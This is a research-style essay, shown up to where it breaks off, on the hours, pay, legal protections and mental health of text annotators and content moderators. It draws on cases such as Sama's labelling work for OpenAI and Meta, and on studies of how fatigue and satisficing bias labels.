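Platform work arrives in batches. A requester might release 1,000 items, which the annotators who are online take until none are left. If each item takes two minutes and 100 people share them equally, everyone gets 20 minutes of work. With 400 people online, each gets five minutes, and the requester has the labels 15 minutes sooner. The extra 300 people cost the platform almost nothing because it pays only for finished items, so it has little reason to limit how many annotators it registers.

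Annotators log in early and check often for new tasks. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes María, a mother of two in Caracas who begins looking for tasks on Remotasks at 4 a.m. If she logs in 15 minutes late, other people may have taken them all. She then refreshes the page through the day while she looks after her family. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux et al., 2025) found that 51 percent of women and 38 percent of men checked for new work more than once a day.

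Waiting for work lowers annotators' hourly pay. It also makes it hard for them to sleep, travel or accept a shift somewhere else, because they may have to start at any moment.

### Who pays for a break

A contractor on a piece rate can stop at any time but earns nothing while resting. At 30 cents for a two-minute item, a ten-minute break means five fewer items and $1.50 less pay. Two such breaks in a four-hour session reduce earnings from $36 to $33. The loss is larger if a batch runs out during the break, so contractors lose most by resting while work is available.

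An hourly employee with paid breaks may still have to make up the time by working faster. An annotator who must label 400 posts in eight hours has 72 seconds for each. Two paid 15-minute breaks reduce that to 67.5 seconds if the target stays the same. The vendor pays for the half hour but still gets 400 labeled posts. It would have to lower the target to 375 posts to keep the pace at 72 seconds each.

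Moderators told Tighanimine and colleagues that when the office was short-staffed, they had to stay until they had cleared the whole queue. Sometimes they finished so late that public transport had stopped running.

### What surveys and contracts record about hours

No survey has measured the hours of text annotators as a separate group. The three main recent studies cover mixed groups or moderators.

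| Study | Workers | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond and colleagues | 639 people in Egypt who completed a survey between May and September 2024 | Mixed platform tasks, including text and image labelling, transcription, app testing and liking posts |
| Mushro | 30 people in Latin America, surveyed between May and August 2025 | Mixed annotation of text, images and audio |
| Tighanimine and colleagues | Five people in Kenya and Nigeria who worked for Teleperformance or Sama | Content moderation, with some customer service |

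The Egyptian respondents spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and 15 percent worked seven days a week. They worked most often between 5 and 9 in the morning. Raymond and colleagues don't explain this, but nearly half the respondents had another job, usually full-time, and the early morning may have been their only free time. Work was spread evenly over the week except for a dip on Sunday, although the Egyptian weekend is Friday and Saturday. Raymond and colleagues infer that the respondents mostly worked for clients in countries where Sunday is the day off.

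These hours are shorter than those in a 2018 survey by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. Its 3,500 respondents, from 75 countries, worked an average of 18.6 hours a week, and 36 percent worked every day. The difference doesn't show that the work has become lighter, because Raymond and colleagues surveyed a single country and recruited on just two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker. Three quarters of their respondents depended on platform income to pay their bills, so many would probably have worked longer if they had found more tasks. A minority may also have worked long days that aren't visible in the average.

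Mushro gives no figure for weekly hours. The women surveyed most often mentioned low pay and missing benefits as problems, followed by a shortage of tasks, trouble managing their time, anxiety and long hours of sitting. Of all respondents, 71 percent had two or more jobs. This evidence is thin, and although the paper is about women, men answered too. The published share of women, 68.8 percent, matches 11 out of 16 answers and no other count up to 30, so almost half of the 30 respondents may have skipped the question about gender. Mushro is also affiliated with Sapien AI, a labelling company.

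The employment records are firmer evidence because they came from the employers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The regulation can apply to people outside Europe if the organisation has an establishment in the EU. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has an office in the Netherlands. With help from Tighanimine and colleagues, three moderators sent requests to Teleperformance and two to Sama. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, then handed over some of the data they held. Four of the five workers obtained a contract or a letter of appointment.

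The Teleperformance documents set a week of 45 to 48 hours, in shifts assigned by supervisors, and let the company require additional hours when business needed them. Sama's contracts obliged employees to give their full attention during business hours and "at such other times as may be necessary", for no extra pay. Both companies operated around the clock. Sama renewed one worker's contract for a year at a time, then for one week, then for three months, which would make most people hesitate to refuse a late shift. Tighanimine and colleagues acknowledge that five people can't represent the industry, but the clauses look like standard wording and probably applied to many other workers.

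There is even less information about permitted breaks, and none of the three studies gives their number or length. Tighanimine and colleagues cite earlier research in which closely monitored moderators had too few breaks, and Mushro repeats a press report about data-work offices where people could not leave their desks to use the toilet. We can't tell from either claim what is normal for people who label text. Secrecy partly explains the gap. Sama's confidentiality agreement was broad enough to cover working hours and performance standards, and it bound people for five years after they left.

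### Why many annotators want to choose their hours

Many annotators would not trade irregular hours for a fixed shift. Egyptian respondents said they did platform work mainly for the money, but a preference for working from home was also important. Someone with a full-time job can label text before breakfast but could not take a second job in an office.

Some annotators also have few alternatives. María fits her hours around unpaid care that she can't hand to anyone else, in a country where reliable jobs are scarce. Mushro expects platform annotation to grow among migrants without papers and people with disabilities, whom other employers may be unwilling or unable to hire. If a law required platforms to put everyone on a schedule, some of these people would lose their income.

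The freedom to choose working hours is least useful to the annotators who most need the money. A hobbyist can ignore a batch of tasks that appears at 4 a.m., but someone who depends on the income can't. Platforms could help these annotators without assigning shifts, by announcing batches in advance or admitting fewer people to each project. Requesters would then wait a little longer for their labels, and some annotators would not be admitted at all.

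### GlobalLogic and the Kenyan code

In August 2025, more than 200 workers at GlobalLogic and its subcontractors who rated and edited answers for Google's AI products lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs. Bansal reported in Wired the following month that the layoffs came during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two workers had complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees who organise. One said they were dismissed for raising the issue of pay transparency, and the other for speaking up on behalf of colleagues. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

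Mushro cites the episode as a case of AI developers avoiding legal battles by laying off workers who organise. The timing is consistent with that, but there are other explanations. One worker was told that the project was winding down, and documents that Wired saw suggested that the raters were training a system to do the rating automatically. The two complaints concern individual dismissals, so they can't establish why the other workers lost their jobs. Contractors on a platform could not have complained to the board, because American labour law protects the right to organise only for employees.

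Platform workers have had similar trouble. A participant in one of Raymond and colleagues' focus groups recalled that people were banned after complaining together about a rate cut. Public scrutiny has helped employees somewhat more. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on working conditions, initially found that Sama met none of its standards. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored five out of ten in 2023, but only three in the next evaluation.

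In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association has proposed a code that includes a right to breaks. Unless the government makes it law, the code would bind only the companies that adopt it. Its value would also depend on how workers are paid. Office employees would need lower targets to allow for the breaks, while contractors on a piece rate, who are already free to stop, would need to be paid for the time.

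### The EU Platform Work Directive

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). They appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania, listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating bills.

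The directive makes it easier for platform workers to establish that they are employees, which matters for rest because EU law entitles employees to a break in any working day longer than six hours. It does not itself set working hours. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also lists rights to be informed about automated management, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. An annotator who loses access to a project because of a computed accuracy score could use these rights.

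The directive covers platform work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it does not cover an annotator in Nairobi who works for a French platform. The data-protection regulation did have an effect outside the EU. It helped the African moderators get copies of their contracts, but it did not change the working hours in them.

### The ILO convention

The ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty on platform work, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling among the kinds of work the treaty covers. The United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained. The delegates ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance.

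The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) can protect annotators outside Europe, but only in countries that ratify it. Each of these countries must apply the rules to platforms that operate, and people who work, in its territory. The convention takes effect twelve months after two countries have ratified it. Campaigns for ratification are at an early stage. *Mauritius*, a notice from the international union federation BWI, describes unions there lobbying the labour minister in September.

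Egypt's 2025 labour law does not mention platform work, and Raymond and colleagues conclude that it leaves platform workers, including annotators, without a guaranteed minimum wage or a way to resolve disputes. If Egypt ratified the convention, these workers would gain access to dispute resolution, a written explanation of automated decisions that seriously harm their access to work, and a review if a platform closes their account or withholds pay. The convention would only require governments to consider extending minimum-wage rules to the self-employed.

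The ILO's 2026 convention on platform work does not limit the working day, guarantee rest breaks or require pay for waiting. It does require governments to take measures to prevent injuries to platform workers' health, and De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, counts unpaid waiting and intense work among the risks. Workers may also withdraw from "imminent and serious danger" without suffering undue consequences. De Stefano gives the example of an exhausted driver who logs off. An annotator who is tired after nine hours of reading would find it much harder to prove danger.

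De Stefano advised the workers' side in the negotiations and tends to read the text generously. That reading matters most when a contract sends disputes to a distant court. Under the convention, the law of the country where people work should "preferably" govern their terms, but exceptions are allowed and the contract is taken into account. De Stefano argues that a platform can't rely on a foreign-law clause that would deprive workers of a practical remedy, because another article provides for easy access to one. No court has yet ruled on this argument, and without it a Kenyan annotator owed $40 for work might have to sue in California.

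The convention defines a platform as a business that organises or facilitates work through digital technologies and automated decision-making. A vendor's labelling office where human supervisors assign the shifts may fall outside that definition, unless it supplies workers to a platform as an intermediary. Its staff would then have to rely on ordinary employment law and on inspectors who enforce it.

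## Effects of the work on mental health

Annotation can harm people's mental health through disturbing text, insecure income, secrecy, isolation or monotony. Researchers have studied the effects of disturbing material far more than those of the other factors, mostly in content moderators, who look at images and videos as well as text.

### How researchers measure the harm

Interviews can record symptoms such as nightmares but can't show how common they are, so researchers measure that using questionnaires with fixed scoring rules. The PCL-5, a standard questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), has 20 questions about the past month, each scored from 0 to 4. A total above the low thirties suggests that someone may have PTSD, but only a clinical assessment can confirm it, because depression or poor sleep can also raise the score.

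Under DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, repeated exposure to details of real deaths or sexual violence can count as a cause of PTSD, and this includes reading them on a screen if that is part of the job. An annotator who reads invented stories of abuse may have the same intrusive images as someone with PTSD but still fall outside the definition. A study that counts only diagnoses could therefore miss some of the distress that text causes.

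In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) surveyed moderators with standard questionnaires and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of them. Moderators who saw disturbing material more often reported more distress. This makes the material a likely cause, although distressed people may remember more of what they saw. The link was weaker among moderators with supportive colleagues.

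### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-documented case of harm from text alone involves the vendor Sama. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending it tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in detail. About three dozen employees in Kenya labelled them, working in three teams on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects such text, and later added it to ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the employees.

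Sama disputed much of what they told him:

| Condition | Employees and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three employees | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $1.44 for junior annotators, up to $2 for those who checked their work | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four; two were offered only group sessions, and one asked repeatedly for individual sessions and was refused | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

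The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. If they averaged 400 words, reading 250 of them at 240 words a minute would take about seven hours, and reading 70 would take about two. The employees said they rarely saw a counsellor because of pressure to be productive, which is plausible if they had 250 passages to read but much less so if they had 70.

Junior annotators had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month. They also received a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and could earn commission for speed and accuracy. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, slightly more than the annotators took home. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

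All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a passage about a man abusing an animal in front of a child. Four interviews are too few to establish how many of the three dozen workers were affected, and Perrigo doesn't report any clinical assessments. The evidence about pay is stronger because it includes payslips and contracts.

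OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit content, gave sensitive material to specially trained staff and let people opt out without penalty. This wording suggests that OpenAI relied on Sama's account of these protections.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said that a separate OpenAI project to collect images had turned out to include illegal categories. Sama had by then delivered 1,400 images, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted or opened such images. But managers told four employees that Sama cancelled because of an article TIME had just published about its Facebook moderators.

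The cancellation ended the annotators' exposure to the content, but most moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One employee recalled that when managers said the company didn't want to expose them to such content again, the annotators replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

### Sama's liquidation

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would end all its text and moderation work, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and cut about 200 jobs. It continued to label data for Meta, Facebook's parent company, and some of this material was also disturbing. According to the AI Incident Database, Sama's workers reported seeing nudity, sex and bank cards in recordings from Meta's smart glasses, sometimes of people who did not know they were being filmed.

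Meta then ended the contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep the work, then issued redundancy notices on 16 April. Many of the affected staff worked on AI training, and they had six days' notice, according to Booth's *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama promised them counselling and help with the transition.

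On 9 November 2026, Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, revealed a letter in which Sama told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits. Years of litigation must have been expensive, but seven months earlier the company had also lost a contract that employed more than 1,000 people, and its letter is not a neutral source on which did more damage.

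### The Kenyan lawsuits

The main cases concern Facebook moderators, and none is known to depend on the text project for OpenAI. Daniel Motaung led an attempt to unionise Sama's moderators in 2019, and Sama dismissed him. According to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026), the dismissal letter said he had put the relationship with Facebook at risk, while Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Meta and Sama have been in court since 2022 over low wages and poor mental health support. Moderators who lost their jobs when Sama left the moderation business have since claimed unfair dismissal and allege that Meta told Majorel, another vendor, not to hire them.

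Meta argued that a Kenyan employment court had no power over a foreign company, and that it had never employed the moderators. A judge ruled in April 2023 that the court could hear the dismissal claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* reports that the Court of Appeal has since rejected Meta's appeal as "devoid of merit". The rulings establish that the moderators can sue in Kenya, but not whether the work made them ill or whether Meta is liable for it.

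The Guardian reported in December 2024 that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 of the 185 claimants in the same litigation and classed 81 percent as having severe PTSD. A clinician's assessment is better evidence than a questionnaire, and the figure is too high to dismiss. But the 144 volunteered, were seeking compensation, and were not compared with Kenyans in other badly paid, insecure jobs. They had also watched videos of killings and abuse, so the result can't be applied to people who read text.

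The petitioners want more than $1.6 billion, according to HapaKenya (2026). Thirty former moderators are asking Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings each, or about $920,000 at 130 shillings to the dollar.

The dispute was still open in mid-November 2026. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Sama's liquidation makes Meta's liability more important, because workers who win a judgment against a company without assets may recover very little. A ruling that a client must look after the health of a vendor's staff could also help annotators, who work under similar contracts.

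### How many data workers see graphic content

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025. Two thirds had some exposure to graphic content. Sixty workers (45 percent of the sample) saw it every day, and another 25 saw it every other day. Nearly all respondents labelled data, but half also moderated content, and exposure was especially common in that group.

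The questionnaire had ten questions about exposure to unpleasant material and working conditions, and took about five minutes. It did not measure mental health, so it can't show how many respondents were distressed. Respondents with more exposure did not consistently earn more, even after Wilson and colleagues took hours and experience into account. This casts doubt on the idea that employers pay extra for unpleasant material, and Sama's $70 bonus may therefore have been unusual.

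Of the respondents who said they had worked directly for a big technology company, 51 percent saw graphic content every day, compared with 36 percent of the others. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because the survey did not separate current jobs from past ones. The comparison also calls for caution because some of the 51 people who named OpenAI as a direct employer may well have been on a vendor's payroll while labelling data for OpenAI.

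Wilson and colleagues recruited through a messaging channel organised by a data workers' collective, which may attract people with bad experiences. This kind of selection can greatly distort a percentage. Suppose 200 of 1,000 workers see graphic content every day, and 30 percent of them answer a survey, compared with 10 percent of the other 800. The researchers would receive 60 answers from the exposed group and 80 from the rest, and would estimate daily exposure at 43 percent when the true figure is 20 percent. People who became too ill to work may also have left the channel, which would bias the results in the other direction.

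*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), written by the Aapti Institute for Germany's development agency, GIZ, covers South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. It links repeated exposure to violent or abusive material with anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms consistent with PTSD, and describes access to trauma-informed support as extremely limited. Aapti drew on existing research and on consultations with workers, labour organisers, researchers, journalists and policy specialists. These sources are good for identifying harms and where they occur, but can't show how common the harms are. The report also groups moderators with annotators of sensitive data, so it is hard to tell how much applies to text annotation.

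### People who label hate speech for research

Academic hate-speech projects often run for weeks or months, and the annotators may be students or the researchers themselves. AlEmadi and Zaghouani (2024) reviewed the literature in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies* and concluded that long exposure to hate speech affects the mental and physical health of annotators and researchers. They did not follow a group of annotators.

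A direct test would measure annotators' symptoms before, during and after a project that involves hateful text. It would also need a comparison group that labels harmless text, such as hotel reviews, for the same pay and hours, to separate the effect of the hateful text from the effect of eight hours at a screen. Assigning people to the two groups at random would improve the test, although an ethics committee might reasonably object to exposing people to abuse only for an experiment. Projects that need the labels anyway could stagger the start dates and compare annotators who have begun with those who are waiting.

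An average could also hide large differences between annotators. A post that attacks Muslims is likely to affect a Muslim annotator more than most. Requesters have good reason to recruit people from the groups under attack, because they recognise insults that others miss, but this assigns the most upsetting posts to the people those posts target.

### Insecure income, secrecy and monotony

Researchers who study insecure income rarely use a clinical scale to measure mental health. Some of Mushro's respondents in Latin America mentioned anxiety, but the survey could not show what caused it. Most of the Americans whom Moss and colleagues surveyed were content with their level of stress. These results are compatible because most of the Americans did not depend on the money, and losing access to a platform is less frightening for someone with another income.

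The best evidence on the effects of a steady data job comes from a randomised trial, though it measured earnings and employment rather than mental health. According to Vota, the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar studied 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received both training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 percent more a month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower. Training without the referral made no difference after two and a half years.

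The benefit came from the job, so many of the staff whom Sama dismissed in April 2026 had a lot to lose. Losing the job probably affected their mental health, but Vota notes that nobody has measured even the economic effect of so many people with the same skills looking for work in one city at once. The trial took place while Sama was hiring.

Secrecy agreements can make distress worse by cutting people off from help. GIZ reports that these agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm or seeking redress. An annotator who has spent the day reading about torture may be afraid to tell a partner or friend what is wrong. Someone who works alone at home also lacks the supportive colleagues who seemed to protect the moderators in Spence and colleagues' survey. It is reasonable to infer from this research on moderators that secrecy worsens annotators' distress, but a study comparing annotators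 with and without such agreements would be more convincing. Fear of speaking also limits the evidence, and all four of Perrigo's interviewees asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods.

Monotony is the least studied of these problems, partly because it seldom occurs alone. An annotator who labels 400 short posts in a day is bored, but also has to meet a target while software records the pace. GIZ says tracking keystrokes, errors and productivity increases stress. A fair test of monotony would vary the mix of tasks while keeping the target and the monitoring the same.

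Little has been published on the mental health of people who rank chatbot answers, and the work varies widely. Someone who compares recipes all afternoon has little to be upset by, but an annotator on a safety project may have to think up cruel or violent requests, as did the former Outlier worker who had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave. Writing such material could be harder than reading it, because the writer has to imagine it first, or easier, because the writer is in control, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

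### Which protections work

Psychologists have tested content warnings more thoroughly than any other protection. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined earlier experiments and found that warnings made people more anxious before they saw the material and did not make it less upsetting. The experiments did not study annotators, who read such texts for hours, but there is no obvious reason why warnings would work better after many passages. It is still right to warn annotators before they accept a job, so that they can refuse it.

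*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) gives practical advice on protecting the people who work with such text. GIZ calls for occupational health standards for high-risk data work. Experiments have not shown which measures help text annotators most.

A right to skip items makes sense even without experimental evidence, but annotators have to be able to use it without losing pay. An annotator who skips ten of 60 items at 30 cents each loses $3 of $18 unless the requester supplies other items or pays for the skipped ones. At Sama, the bonus for explicit content made up 29 percent of combined basic pay and bonus. If annotators who opted out would have lost that bonus, as their colleagues did after the cancellation, OpenAI's claim that they could opt out "without penalization" was wrong in practice.

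In one survey, moderators who saw more disturbing content reported more distress, which gives some indirect support for limiting annotators' exposure. However, neither that survey nor any trial has established a safe number of passages a day. The benefit of rotation, in which annotators take turns at the disturbing material, is less clear. If ten people each read 200 abusive passages a day and ten more join to share the work, each reads 100, but twice as many people are exposed. If harm rises in proportion to the number of passages, total harm stays the same. Rotation reduces total harm only if each person's second 100 passages do more damage than the first 100, which seems likely but is unproven.

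Changing how images look can make them less distressing to review. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested two such changes on people reviewing real content and measured their mood with a standard questionnaire. Showing the images in grey reduced the emotional impact, while blurring them completely made the work difficult. Text has no good equivalent, because annotators have to read the words to label them. Requesters can instead reduce the number of passages people read by having a language model label the obvious cases, though the doubtful ones left for people may be no less unpleasant.

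Counselling is the support that vendors cite most often. Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time, and Facebook told Perrigo that its contractors had to offer support, pay and benefits among the best in the industry. These statements don't show how many annotators used counselling, whether doing so made them lose pay or fall behind their targets, or whether they felt better afterwards. There appears to be no controlled trial of counselling for text annotators. The Sama employees' complaints don't show that counselling is ineffective, because they said they received very little of it.

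Paid recovery time is also untested in this work, though its cost is easy to estimate. Fifteen paid minutes after every two hours of explicit text would raise labour costs by 12.5 percent if the vendor lowered targets to match. OpenAI valued its contracts with Sama at about $150,000, so even if the full price had risen by the same percentage, the increase would have been about $19,000.

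## How tiredness can change a label and the model trained on it

Long hours and missed breaks tire annotators and may also change the labels they give. Fatigue is a fall in attention or effort that comes from time on a task and goes away with rest. Its effect on a dataset depends on the kind of error it causes. Errors in no particular direction (label noise) mostly average out when a requester collects many labels, but errors in one direction (label bias) remain.

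### Attention during a long watch

Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since 1948, when Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for small irregular movements. People missed more of these movements after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. In Mackworth's own experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

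Someone watching for signals can start missing them for more than one reason. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) uses signal detection theory to distinguish changes in sensitivity from changes in the criterion. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a signal from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they report one. An annotator will miss more toxic posts if their sensitivity falls or their criterion becomes stricter, but lower sensitivity also makes them flag more harmless posts by mistake, while a stricter criterion makes them flag fewer. The share of toxic posts found is therefore not enough to tell which change has happened.

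According to Klein and Feltmate, a stricter criterion is the most consistent result of long watches. Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity also falls. Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded in the 1970s that it usually didn't, and that the loss was around 20 percent when it did. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found some loss in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many watching tasks are so easy that people make almost no false reports even at the start. False reports then can't fall any further, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity.

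Thomson and colleagues tested this with words, so their experiment is unusually relevant to text annotation. People had to respond when a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, the other words included creatures without four legs, and these near misses produced enough false reports to measure. On the targets and near misses alone, sensitivity held steady and only the criterion became stricter. Other researchers have criticised the argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far if it rules out sensitivity loss in all cases.

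People may also stop paying attention for a few moments. During these lapses they make neither correct reports nor false alarms, so the result is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large study with a method that allowed for lapses, they found evidence of lapses rather than of a loss of sensitivity.

There is no agreed explanation for this. In some theories, a long watch drains a limited mental resource, which *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* calls resource depletion. In others, the task is so dull that the mind wanders. The criterion can also become stricter in someone who isn't tired, because people often begin by expecting more targets than there are and report fewer as they learn the true rate. An annotator looking for hate speech might apply the label too often in the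 first hour and less often after that, and a night's sleep would not reverse the change.

Annotators also differ from watchers in ways that probably help them. A watcher has to catch a brief, rare event, while an annotator can reread a post that stays on the screen. Annotators must also label every item, so a lapse leads to a careless label rather than no response.

### Settling for an easier answer

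Survey researchers call this kind of careless answering "satisficing". *Determining Survey Satisficing of Online Longitudinal Survey Data* describes answering a question properly as four steps: interpreting it, searching memory, combining what comes to mind into a judgement, and reporting the judgement. Someone who satisfices does the middle two steps half-heartedly or skips them, and gives the first answer that seems acceptable.

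*Cascading Biases* (2022) looked for satisficing among annotators who wrote questions about a text. It treated little time spent and short questions as likely signs, but warned that a short question may follow a good deal of thought. Perhaps only a small minority of annotators satisfice habitually. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) classed about 7 percent of workers who described images as satisficers, and about 2 percent of workers in a question-answering task. The satisficers' image descriptions were correct but so general that they would have fitted almost any picture.

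An annotator who picks from a list can save even more effort by repeating the last label. Survey researchers call this straightlining, but *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* cautions that identical answers in a row can be valid, as they often are in toxicity labelling. If 90 percent of posts are harmless, the next ten are all harmless about 35 percent of the time, compared with about once in a thousand if half are harmless. A run of identical labels is therefore more suspicious in some datasets than in others. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that runs grew longer over successive batches, mainly for two of its three annotators. Beck (2023), in *Quality aspects of annotated data*, noted that researchers had hardly studied straightlining or excessive speed in annotation.

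Beck argues that annotation can borrow from survey research, because in both tasks people are shown something and choose from a fixed set of answers. The survey evidence is stronger, since some of it comes from experiments that randomised question order. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) report one such experiment, which used interviews of two to three hours in rural Liberia and Malawi. Each household got the same questions, but some got a given question up to half an hour later than others. When interviewers read out a fixed list of items, such as foods the household might have bought, an additional hour of interviewing made people about 10 to 19 percent more likely to report nothing for an item. Reported food spending fell by 25 percent per additional hour.

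Tired respondents understated their spending more often than they overstated it. One reason may be that answering "no" often lets a respondent skip the follow-up questions. Jeong and colleagues think mental effort matters too, because the decline also appeared within later rounds of a phone survey, when people already knew which answers led to more questions.

Many labelling forms make it tempting to choose the answer that takes less work. Marking a post "toxic" may open further questions about its target and the kind of abuse, while marking it "not toxic" brings up the next post. Annotators paid by the piece also earn faster if they choose "not toxic".

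The effect doesn't always appear. Jeong and colleagues cite a similar experiment with farmers in Kenya that didn't find it. But a Bank of Canada study, *I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!*, found that scores on financial literacy questions were 5 to 15 percent lower when the questions came at the end of a survey.

Evidence from people at work is also mixed, so a long shift may not always lead to worse decisions. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, which were less accurate when an analyst issued many in a day, but busy days may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no evidence of the effect in the judgements of staff at a national telephone medical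 service. They point out that most earlier studies were searches for patterns in existing records, with no predictions stated in advance.

### Fatigue, boredom, practice and changed readings

Drift is any change over time in how an annotator applies the labels. Fatigue is only one possible cause, and a requester who mistakes another cause for fatigue may offer a break that doesn't help.

Practice usually counteracts fatigue. *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests* explains that when a task is complex enough, improvement from practice can offset or outweigh the effects of fatigue. An annotator who is still learning may therefore be getting more tired even if their accuracy stays steady through a session. An annotator who gets faster without making more mistakes has probably learned the task, but if mistakes also increase, they may be tired,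 bored or behind on a target.

Boredom is harder to separate from tiredness, because a long run of similar posts causes both. One test is to change the task. An annotator who is merely bored with forum posts should recover when switched to restaurant reviews, while a tired one should do worse on the reviews too. *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* (Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design of this kind, in which one group does a demanding task and another an easy one before both do the same second task. The group that did the demanding task generally does worse on the second.

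A changed reading of the guidelines produces another pattern in the labels. Suppose that after 200 posts an annotator decides that swearing without a target isn't toxic. Labels then change only for posts with untargeted swearing, and they stay changed the next morning. The order of posts can also affect labels without any fatigue, since a post may seem milder after a worse one.

Rest should reverse fatigue, but a short break may not be long enough to show whether an annotator was tired. *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control* describes an experiment in which 30 minutes of rest did not undo the effects of 30 minutes of mental arithmetic, and an hour undid them only partly. In another experiment, people still felt tired up to an hour after a demanding task, although their performance on a vigilance test showed no impairment after half an hour. Asking annotators whether they feel tired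 may therefore give a misleading picture of how well they are working.

A good test for fatigue would show annotators posts in random order, so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones, and repeat some posts at the start and end of a session and again after a long break. If labels change by the end of the session and change back after the break, that suggests fatigue.

### One post, one threshold

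A numerical example helps distinguish noise from bias. Suppose an annotator marks a post toxic when its perceived severity passes a threshold. One post's true severity is 0.3 above the threshold, so "toxic" is the right label. But perceived severity varies from reading to reading, with a standard deviation of 1, so the post sometimes seems milder than it is. If perceived severity is normally distributed around the true value, a rested annotator has a 62% chance of marking the post toxic.

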